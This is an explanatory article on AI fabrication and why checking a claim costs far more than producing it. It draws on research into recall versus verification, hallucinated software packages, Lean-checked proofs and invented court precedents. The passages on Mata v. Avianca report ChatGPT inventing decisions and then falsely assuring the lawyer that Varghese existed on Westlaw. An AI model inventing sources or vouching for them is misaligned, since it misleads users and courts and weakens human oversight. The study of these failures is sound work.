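# AI fabrication where checking a claim costs far more than making it

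## What it costs to make a claim and to check it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is fabricated. A fabrication is a specific claim, name, quotation or source that a model presents as fact but that has no basis in the record. Research papers often call it hallucination. A model produces such a claim in seconds, while the checker, meaning whoever has to establish whether it is true, may need a day. The checking cost is the time, money, access and expertise the checker needs, and the cost gap is the difference between that and the cost of making the claim. The gap matters for AI safety because people oversee these systems largely by reading their output, and this oversight becomes less effective where reading alone cannot distinguish true claims from false ones.

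Suppose someone asks a model about the ground beetles of a Finnish river and the answer includes *Bembidion tarvosense* Lindqvist, 1934. The genus is real and holds more than a thousand species. The rest is invented for this example, but it looks real because the Latin ending agrees with the genus, the surname suits the region and the date is plausible. To reject the name, a checker would start with the online catalogues of species. The name is missing from them, but this is weak evidence, because catalogues are incomplete and old names drop out of use when a later author moves a species to another genus or merges it with a similar one. So the checker tries other spellings and other genera, then looks for the original description by checking whether a Lindqvist published on beetles in 1934. If the model has supplied a journal and a page, somebody has to find the volume, perhaps on paper in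 a museum library. If that page is about something else, the reference is wrong, but the beetle might still exist. The checker finally writes to a specialist in the genus, who does not recognise the name.

Checking whether a beetle exists takes expertise to know that names move between genera, access to the old journals, and hours to search them. The search ends when the checker finds the beetle's description, but an invented beetle has none, so the checker has to judge when enough places have come up empty to stop. False claims therefore tend to take more work to check than true ones, unless a complete index exists, in which case one failed lookup is enough to show that the claim is false.

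Every new checker also has to repeat the work. Ma (2026) makes this point about scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*. An author can record once how a claim rests on its evidence; otherwise, each reader and reviewer has to reconstruct it separately. Ma also offers an explanation for why the problem is recent. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which kept out a lot of worthless work before any reviewer saw it. Language models removed most of the need for both without making review much easier, so the old filters fail even when reviewers work as hard as before. Ma infers this from the effort each task requires and does not measure it, but the beetle fits the argument well, because in 1990 anyone able to forge that name convincingly would have known enough to supply a real one.

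### Why models invent

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts its billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. For code or arithmetic, a program can compute the reward by running tests or comparing results. For much other writing, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.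 The reward therefore depends on what raters think of an answer, and a rater with a few minutes per comparison will not write to a specialist to check a claim.

Invented species names look convincing because language models are trained to predict text. A training corpus contains many thousands of species names, so a model learns their form thoroughly: genus, Latin epithet, surname, year. But any one obscure beetle may appear in the corpus once or never. Its name is a long-tail fact, and a model can learn what such facts look like without learning which are true. When asked for one, the model still computes probabilities for the next token, and the most likely continuation has the right form whether or not it is true. For a well-calibrated model after pretraining, there is even a statistical lower bound on the rate of such errors. The model could also output "I don't know", but that is one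 continuation among many, and training on text prediction doesn't particularly favour it.

Retrieval is the most common attempt to get around this. Software fetches documents from a database or the web and gives them to the model before or while it answers, so that the model can copy a fact from a page instead of reconstructing it from memory. This helps when the search finds the right document. But an answer can now cite a real source that does not support it, so a checker has to read the source.

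### When a check is worth its price

A hypothetical example shows how a cost gap can lead to errors that nobody catches. In this example, a claim is false with probability *p*, and accepting a false claim costs *L*. A check costs *c* and catches a false claim with probability *d*. Someone who never checks expects to lose *p·L* per claim. Someone who always checks expects to lose *c + p·(1 − d)·L*, which is the cost of the check plus the expected loss from errors it misses. Checking costs less than not checking when *p·d·L* exceeds *c*.

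Suppose an undetected error costs 1,000 (*L*), and a check costs 100 (*c*) and catches 90% of errors (*d*). If a model is wrong one time in five (*p* = 0.2), checking prevents an expected loss of 180 per claim (*p·d·L*), which is more than the check costs. With checking, the expected cost is 120 per claim, and 2% of all claims are undetected errors. If a better model is wrong one time in twenty, *p·d·L* falls to 45, which is less than the cost of a check, so a sensible checker stops checking. The expected cost falls to 50 per claim, but the share of undetected errors rises to 5%.

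| Error rate *p* | Cost of a check *c* | Benefit of checking *p·d·L* | Checking pays? | Undetected errors | Expected cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 180 | yes | 2% | 120 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 45 | no | 5% | 50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 45 | yes | 0.5% | 25 |

The better model leaves the person in the example much better off, so this isn't an argument against better models. But that person now passes on more false claims than before, as they would at any error rate between 2% and about 11%, the point at which checking stops being worth the effort. The person is better off and also passes on fewer false claims only when the error rate is below 2%. Checks that take less effort, as in the last row, achieve both much sooner.

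The arithmetic makes the checker's position look better than it is in three ways. It assumes that people know *p*, but in practice they guess it from how the last few answers turned out, and experiments would have to show whether they then check in anything like this pattern. It also assumes that true and false claims take the same effort to check, which the beetle example contradicts. Finally, it treats *d* as fixed, though checks differ greatly in what they can catch. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models use such checks in scientific problems, distinguishes a low-effort local test from a full recomputation and from a superficial look at plausibility, and ties the value of each to the errors it can rule out. Glancing at a species name to see whether it looks right takes almost no effort, but has a *d* close to zero against fabrications because the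 model learned to produce names that look right.

The larger simplification is to assume that whoever does the checking also bears the loss from an error. Often they are different people. A lawyer who files an invented precedent without looking it up saves an hour, which the opposing side and the judge spend instead. If the person deciding whether to check in the first row of the table bears only half the loss, checking is worth 90 to that person, less than its cost of 100. Nobody checks, so 20% of the claims are undetected errors, and the total cost across everyone is 200 instead of the 120 it would have been with checking.

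In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this mismatch. The cost of automating a task falls, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because it takes human time. In their account, the first successful AI products were ones whose output a person could verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. As systems take on longer work in their model, more of it becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms deploy AI for this work anyway because they collect the gains while others share the risk, which is the same incentive as in the lawyer's case. The paper is theoretical and offers little evidence about how much work falls into this category. Its premise that human time sets the cost of verification also holds better for beetles than for, say, mathematics.

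### The gap that runs the other way

Checking a claim can take more effort than fabricating it, even though machine learning has a well-known "generation-verification gap" in which checking is the easier task. In that gap, "generating" means producing a correct answer, and models are often better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one. Fabrication only requires an answer that looks correct, which is far easier to produce. For example, naming a real beetle that somebody described in 1934 is hard, checking a proposed one is somewhat less hard, and making one up takes almost no effort.

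*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides the machine-learning gap into computational, aesthetic and factual versions. The computational version concerns problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test. The aesthetic version concerns readers who can recognise great prose but cannot write it, and is hard to score objectively. The factual version, the one that matters for fabrication, is the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. It is also the only one that lets researchers trace an ability back to particular training sentences.

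To do that, they needed facts that no model had been trained on, so they generated 150, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), on ten paraphrases of each fact. At every pass through the data, they asked each model to name the cure and to judge both the correct statement and an incorrect one. The training data contained none of these questions.

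In all four families, the models learned to judge an answer before they learned to name it. For a stretch of training, a model reliably recognised the right cure but could not produce it, and Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, never fully got past this stage. The loss, the ordinary measure of training progress, fell steadily throughout and did not reveal the gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to name the cure collapsed, while the ability to judge it declined slowly and then levelled off. After the researchers rewrote the training sentences with a new answer, the models gave the new answer instead of the old one, but accepted both when asked to judge. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was wrong, and real news seldom does either.

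Davidson and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in the commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They could not control the models' training data, so they used records from 2002 to 2024 that people write about to very different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. When shown a score, it accepted a correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88%. For facts with this moderate amount of coverage, asking the model to check a candidate answer is therefore considerably more useful than asking it an open question.

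The advantage disappears with less coverage. The researchers describe three stages: with too little data a model can neither produce a fact nor judge it, with more it can judge but not produce it, and with enough it can do both. Models did not reach the last stage on the lottery numbers for any year. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted 3% of the false statements about the share index, 17% of those about basketball and 40% of those about the lottery. In each case the overlap was larger than two independent judges would produce by chance, so asking a second model gives less assurance than it seems to. Catalini and colleagues had warned that AI systems checking each other would share blind spots.

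More reasoning did not fix this. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT 5.4 accepted more of the true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%, down from 64%). Some models, including the smallest GPT 5.4, reasonably declined to produce many of the scarcer facts, but no model declined to judge one. All the models answered from memory, without web search. The false statements were near misses, such as a lottery draw with two numbers altered, which are harder to reject than wild errors. Testing with near misses seems fair here, since a good fabrication is also close to the truth.

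In the earlier arithmetic, a model's check of its own claim has a tiny *c*, but its *d* is lowest where *p* is highest. Sparse training data causes both the high *p* and the low *d*. If a beetle's name appeared too rarely in training for a model to reproduce it, the name probably also appeared too rarely for the model to notice that a substitute is wrong. This is an inference, because Davidson and colleagues did not test obscure names that a model had itself invented, but their results strongly support it. Retrieval avoids some of the difficulty, as they note, though a model still has to judge which retrieved documents to believe.

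### Where checks are cheap

Models fabricate freely in some fields where claims are easy to check. Programmers build software out of packages downloaded from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript. A registry lists every package it offers, so a one-second lookup shows whether a package is available there.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 openly downloadable models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, many of which named a package that does not exist. Because the researchers supplied the false names, the benchmark measures how often models go along with a fabrication and elaborate on it, not how often they start one. Across all models, the answers went along with nonexistent npm packages on 94% of requests and with nonexistent Rust packages on 87%. From the smallest models to the largest, the rate fell from 84% to 32% on requests that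 were impossible in theory, but only from 88% to 61% on requests with plausible but false names. Whether somebody once published a package is a long-tail fact that a model cannot work out by reasoning.

A registry lookup exposes nearly all of these invented package names, but only if someone does it. One model attributed an invented package for cleaning up web input to Microsoft, which gives the reader a reason not to check. Attackers can also register names that models tend to invent, so that the lookup succeeds and the programmer installs hostile code. The lookup also tests only whether a package exists. Across the benchmark, 43% of the fabrications used only real code but made false claims about it in the comments or the explanation, so the checker has to find these by reading.

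Formal mathematics has gone furthest towards making claims easy to check. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. At 17 million lines, the proof was far too long for any referee to read, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Sutherland (2026) timed the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One independent program accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks on other machines and found no errors. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean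 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Checking a Lean proof takes little effort because its maker has to spell out every step before it will pass. Ma would like scientific papers to move some way in the same direction, with authors recording how each claim depends on its evidence. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers. For the Riemann hypothesis, confirming the statement was easy too, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. This step is not always so easy. In the same month, a company announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite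 simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone rests on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The blog's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

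## Invented precedents in court filings

Courts have received thousands of filings with invented precedents, even though a checker can usually learn within a minute whether a case exists. Lawyers cite earlier decisions by name, volume and page, much as biologists cite species by name, author and year, but court decisions are indexed far more completely than beetle species. Unlike most AI output, a filing also goes to an opponent who gains by finding faults and a judge who can demand an explanation and publish the answer.

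### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit as too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers needed precedents to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline. Judge P. Kevin Castel later explained in *Mata v. Avianca* how they got them.

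Steven Schwartz, who did the research, said he had only practised in state courts, and his firm's account with the research service Fastcase gave limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a powerful search engine. He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases. ChatGPT answered with summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

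The brief reached the court on 1 March 2023. Schwartz could not practise there, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not opened any of the cases. Schwartz searched for the leading case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and found nothing. He knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation. His testimony is unclear on whether he searched before he filed the brief or some weeks later. He told Castel, "I just never thought it could be made up," and said he had supposed that the cases might be unpublished or hard to find.

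Avianca's lawyers checked the cases next. On 15 March they told the court that they could not find most of them, naming seven, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca passed this reply to Schwartz without reading it. The court ran its own search, failed to find several of the cases, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. He filed eight, some only as excerpts. ChatGPT had invented six of them.

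The court could check much more once it had the copies. According to Castel's order of 4 May 2023, the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number and the page in the printed reports each belonged to another case. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, had the decision. One of the three judges named on it sat on a different appeals court. The text began with a claim over the death of a Mr Varghese, then described a different Mr Varghese who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It cited other decisions that did not exist and real ones that were irrelevant. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. That answer is consistent with the poor judgement of sparsely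 documented facts that Davidson and colleagues later measured.

The lawyers first admitted the truth on 25 May. On 22 June, after a hearing, Castel ordered both lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith, mostly because they had stood by the cases after the warnings, and wrote that the record would look different if they had admitted the truth in March or April. He also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late. Avianca's lawyers did not ask for their fees, so their side bore the cost of exposing the cases. The opposing firm, the court and a clerk in another city had spent nearly four months dealing with invented cases that Schwartz had produced with a few short prompts.

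### What the count includes

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) identifies an earlier such ruling, issued eight days before *Mata*, about a plaintiff without a lawyer. Since April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has collected these decisions from around the world in a public database. It held 149 in June 2025. By late December it held 712, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The count was 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,334 on 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

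The total is still climbing, but more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to that date, a pace that would bring the fourth quarter to nearly 200. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. These four figures add up to 1,390, but the total grew by more than 1,600 after late December. Presumably he keeps finding older decisions, and the recent counts will also rise somewhat as he finds more. Judges also rule weeks or months after a filing arrives, so the figures lag behind the filings. Even so, the drop in the last quarter looks too large for late additions alone to erase.

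Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on AI-fabricated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions, at his discretion, where a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. He does not try to track every false citation or every use of AI in court. An entry therefore requires that somebody checked, that the judge thought the result worth writing about, and that Charlotin found the decision. *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's law library, also notes that the record holds only the people who got caught and whose court reported it.

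A fabrication can get past a court that is already alert to AI use. In one entry, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a plaintiff in January 2026 without establishing whether the brief contained any fabrication. PelAIkan, an automatic reference checker that Charlotin developed, then found at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published Canadian decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 and found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions by 42 courts and tribunals. There were seven such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In 54 of the 111 decisions, the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, so 211 is an undercount even of the cases judges noticed. In 29 decisions, the court did not settle whether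 AI was the source. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

Charlotin does not think this is a large number, "all things considered". He has a point, given how many people now use these tools. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in two Californian counties in 2026. A few hundred decisions a quarter worldwide is small compared with that volume, which suggests that most AI-assisted filings cause no recorded trouble. But we can't tell from this comparison how many of those filings were sound and how many were never checked.

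### Who files them

Most of these filings come from people without a lawyer. Of 1,058 American cases as of the start of June 2026, the UNC librarians attribute about 60% to self-represented litigants and 40% to lawyers. In Canada, 87 of the 111 decisions (78%) concerned people representing themselves. Macintosh Zheng argues that these litigants have no reason to suspect a confident, well-formatted list of citations, and that many both represent themselves and use AI because they cannot afford a lawyer.

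Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, traced the firms behind 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases. ChatGPT accounted for 18 of those, but Westlaw's own AI tools appeared in six.

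The 90% figure does not by itself show that small and solo practices are more prone to these errors. Pfefferkorn describes an American legal profession dominated by such practices, so they would make up much of any list of lawyers' mistakes, and she does not compare their share here with their share of all court filings. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing because they have junior staff and paid databases. Schwartz's limited Fastcase account partly fits that explanation, but he already knew where to look up a citation for free.

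### Errors in order of checking cost

An invented case is the easiest of these errors to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts legal mistakes by what catches them. It was written for Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free case database CourtListener. The table below uses Hicks's categories and adds false quotations. The last column shows how many of 50 decisions in Charlotin's database, dated 13 to 26 January 2026, list each error. One decision can list several.

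| Error | What the checker does | What this takes | Decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Looks up the citation | A minute, free, no legal training | 47 |
| False quotation from a real case | Opens the case and searches for the words | Minutes, and access to the full text | 11 |
| Misstated holding or document | Reads the source against the sentence that cites it | Reading time and legal judgement | 16 |
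| Overturned case | Consults a citator, an index of what later courts did with a decision | Usually a paid subscription | 2 |
| Argument that harms the client | Weighs the brief against the whole dispute | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not tracked |

A holding is what a court decided. A brief that misstates a holding makes a misgrounded claim, which means it cites a real source, but the source does not support the claim. Looking up the case does not expose the error, because the case exists. The checker has to read the decision, which may be long, and judge whether it could fairly be read to support the sentence in the brief. Two lawyers may disagree about that, but they can quickly settle whether *Varghese* exists.

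The column on the right probably reflects what courts can easily catch more than what models get wrong. Each of the 16 misstatements appeared in a decision that also noted another kind of error, an invented case in 15 and false quotations in the other. This is what one would expect if judges and opponents start reading closely only after a failed lookup makes them suspicious. They would have no such reason to suspect a brief whose citations all exist.

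The law also affects which errors get recorded. Castel noted in his opinion that an incorrect statement of law is not by itself enough for a sanction under the federal rule he applied, and lawyers misread cases even when they don't use AI. A judge who finds a misstated holding therefore has less reason to write about it and no obvious way to attribute it to a chatbot. *Mata*, for example, became famous for its invented cases, but according to a footnote in the opinion, only one of the real decisions in the brief fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other did so in part.

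The effort of checking does not fully explain which errors courts record, however. False quotations take less work to catch than misstated holdings, yet courts recorded fewer of them in January. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), which covers the database to mid-December 2025, also lists misrepresented precedents ahead of false quotations. Many briefs may quote little. More likely, misstated holdings are so common in these filings that they outnumber false quotations in the record even though more of them go undetected. Measuring how common they are would require fully checking a random sample of filings, including those nobody suspected.

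Errors in filings appear to be shifting towards kinds that are harder to check. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. If models now invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, Charlotin's quarterly count would fall faster than the number of bad filings.

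In the Delaware dispute *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained in January that a brief contained fabricated quotations and false accounts of what cases had decided. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with AI and filed a correction. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of the cases. Fixing those would have required reading the decisions. The lawyer responsible chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. According to Brinsa, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm.

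### Fake cases in the legal databases

Looking up a citation can miss a fake case if the database contains it, and for a few days in June 2023 both Westlaw and Lexis contained *Varghese*. Castel had attached the invented opinion to his own as an appendix, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. According to the UNC Law Library's account, which comes from a librarian who was refreshing both databases that night, they took in the full text of *Varghese* along with the real opinion and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within days both companies had removed the text, added disclaimers and put the fake back as an image, which people can read but software does not treat as a case.

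Westlaw and Lexis now both label decisions that discuss fabricated citations. Westlaw places a note at the top saying that the document discusses unverified citations, probably AI-generated, that they are not the court's own, and that Westlaw has preserved them without links. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a new notice with a pink warning triangle, and planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what kind of fabrication it was. Without such measures, a fake case can be linked to whatever real decision has the same volume and page number, which has occasionally happened in both databases.

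On 5 June 2026 Lexis had its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases at about the same time. The three collections use different criteria, so the difference does not prove that the companies missed any, but some decisions that discuss invented cases probably carry no warning. *Varghese* itself has done little damage. By Lexis's count, other courts have cited *Mata* 289 times, but only one has cited *Varghese*, to illustrate the danger. This is a weak test of the warnings, though, because *Varghese* is the one invented case that most American lawyers have heard of.

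The more serious way for an invented case to enter the record is through a judge who relies on it without knowing it is fake. No court will have discussed the case as a fake, so nothing would trigger a label. This does happen. Bloomberg Government reports that a US senator criticised two federal judges in 2025 for publishing faulty rulings, and Charlotin's January entries include an Indian case with four invented precedents in which a judge had used AI.

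### Moving the cost and lowering it

Sanctions, the oldest remedy, give lawyers a reason to check their citations, but a fine paid to the court, as in *Mata*, doesn't compensate the opponent who found the fakes. Opposing lawyers have since learned to ask for their fees, and the resulting orders put a dollar figure on detection. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute over fictitious citations and holdings in three filings, and ordered payment of up to $10,000 to opposing counsel, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. That is at most about $3,300 per filing. In a 2025 Illinois case, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered fake citations in a single filing. These awards probably cover the argument over sanctions as well as the search, so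 they overstate the cost of looking up a citation, but they are a fair measure of what an invented case costs the other side once it is in a brief.

Fee orders do not reduce the total work of checking, but they make the person who could most easily have avoided it pay for it. This addresses the mismatch in which a lawyer saves an hour and others spend it. Fee orders do not cover the judge's time, however. In Texas, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, faced with a brief whose only genuine case was one the opponent had supplied, complained that her court had "scant resources" for hunting down AI errors. Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst in New York had to research the law on AI misconduct when he should have been settling a routine question of procedure. Most fabrications also bring the filer no financial penalty. Of the 50 January decisions in Charlotin's database, only four are listed with a fine or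 a costs order, while 18 are listed with a warning.

Evidence that sanctions deter fabricated citations is hard to find. Fines usually ranged from $1,500 to $5,000 but rose during 2025, reaching $15,500 in one Oregon case, and the number of decisions still rose steeply that year. The number fell in 2026, after fines had risen but also after models had improved, and nobody has separated the two effects. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in her sample, including one with four in 30 days. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* recounts how the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised after a first warning that it would not happen again. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. A penalty also cannot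 deter someone who does not know that chatbots invent cases. That was Schwartz's defence in 2023, and it remains plausible for many people without lawyers.

Some courts try to intervene earlier by requiring certification or disclosure. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Ontario requires parties to certify that every case is authentic, and Canada's Federal Court requires them to disclose the use of generative AI. These rules make the filer responsible for the check but don't make it any easier. Macintosh Zheng, who has an interest in the question because he is building a citation checker, objects that disclosure does not tell a judge whether the cases are real, and that a person who believes in them will certify them in good faith. *Mata* supports the objection. A signature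 on a federal filing already certified a reasonable inquiry into the law, and LoDuca also signed under penalty of perjury. People who have never heard of the problem may still learn from Florida's rule that there is something to check, but the rule is too recent for anyone to know whether it helps.

Requiring filers to attach their sources gives them more work but makes their citations easier to check. In January 2026 a federal court in Montana ordered a litigant to file paper copies of every authority he cited. One proposal in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) would require everyone, with or without a lawyer, to attach copies of any unpublished cases. The filer then has to find the case, and the opponent can search the copy for a quotation without paying for a database. A filer could generate the copy too, as happened in *Mata*, but an invented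 opinion is much easier to expose than an invented citation because it contains many more details that can be wrong. Reading the case to check its holding still takes as long as before.

Automatic checkers are the only remedy here that directly reduces the work of checking, and they do so mainly for invented cases. Hicks describes Free Law Project's service, which compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it cannot find. A flag shows a checker where to look, but it is not proof, since a genuine decision may be missing from the collection. The service does not test whether a case supports the argument. PelAIkan also reports misrepresentations, though its success in the Topeka case is a single example from its own developer. Free Law Project is also building a free citator, which would let people search for overturned cases without paying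 a subscription fee.

Whether these tools reduce the number of fabrications that reach judges is unknown. People skip looking up citations mainly because they don't suspect anything, not because of the effort. A search is free, takes a minute, and is worth doing even if only a tiny fraction of citations are false. Schwartz did search, but he explained the result away. A court could get around both problems by running a checker on every filing as it arrives and sending any flagged citations to both sides. Macintosh Zheng notes that the legal system has no such systematic checkpoint. One would probably catch most invented cases at very little cost per brief, but somebody would still have to read the decision to catch a misstated holding.

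## Legal research tools that look up sources first

The companies that own the big legal databases sell AI tools that are supposed to prevent invented cases. The tools use retrieval, so the model answers from decisions in the database instead of from memory. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims in the spring of 2024. The vendors have since replaced the tested versions, but the study is still the most careful measurement of how retrieval affects legal errors.

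*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) asked general-purpose models of that period about federal court cases, without retrieval. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) later took 300 answers from that dataset in which a model had stated a case's main holding, and checked them by hand against Westlaw. Only 42 were free of hallucination.

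### The 2024 test

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles written by the company's own lawyers. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval.

The researchers publicly registered 202 questions on 22 March 2024, before running them (with one exception), so that they could not select questions the tools happened to get wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned points on which courts disagree or the law has changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

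People with legal expertise then judged whether each answer was correct and, if it was, also judged its citations. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded, which makes it accurate. A refusal, or "Yes" with no citation, is incomplete. "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. This definition is much broader than fabrication because it includes any misreading of a real case. They used "misgrounded" only for answers that were otherwise correct, but many answers they coded as incorrect also cited a real source that did not support them.

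A fourth coder, who had not seen the other three coders' labels, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with them on 41. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.77. That is good for such a task, but trained readers with written criteria still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
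|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | over 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so this is the study's closest comparison of one model with and without retrieval. It may overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers had told plain GPT-4 not to hedge. On the other hand, a single false statement made a whole answer count as hallucinated, which penalised Westlaw's long answers. Long answers also take more time to check.

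### Real cases that do not support the claim

Retrieval can produce wrong answers that cite real sources. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by somebody else. They think the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. A model answering from memory might well have invented an opinion, which a lookup would have exposed, but checking that *Luther v. Locke* exists does not reveal the error.

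In a more realistic example, about when police may search a car for a driver's identification, Lexis+ AI answered that if the driver cannot produce any, officers may search places where a wallet could be hidden, as the court had allowed in *Arturo D.* It cited *People v. Lopez*, a California decision. *Lopez* is real, but it overturned *Arturo D.*, so the answer presents an abolished rule as current law.

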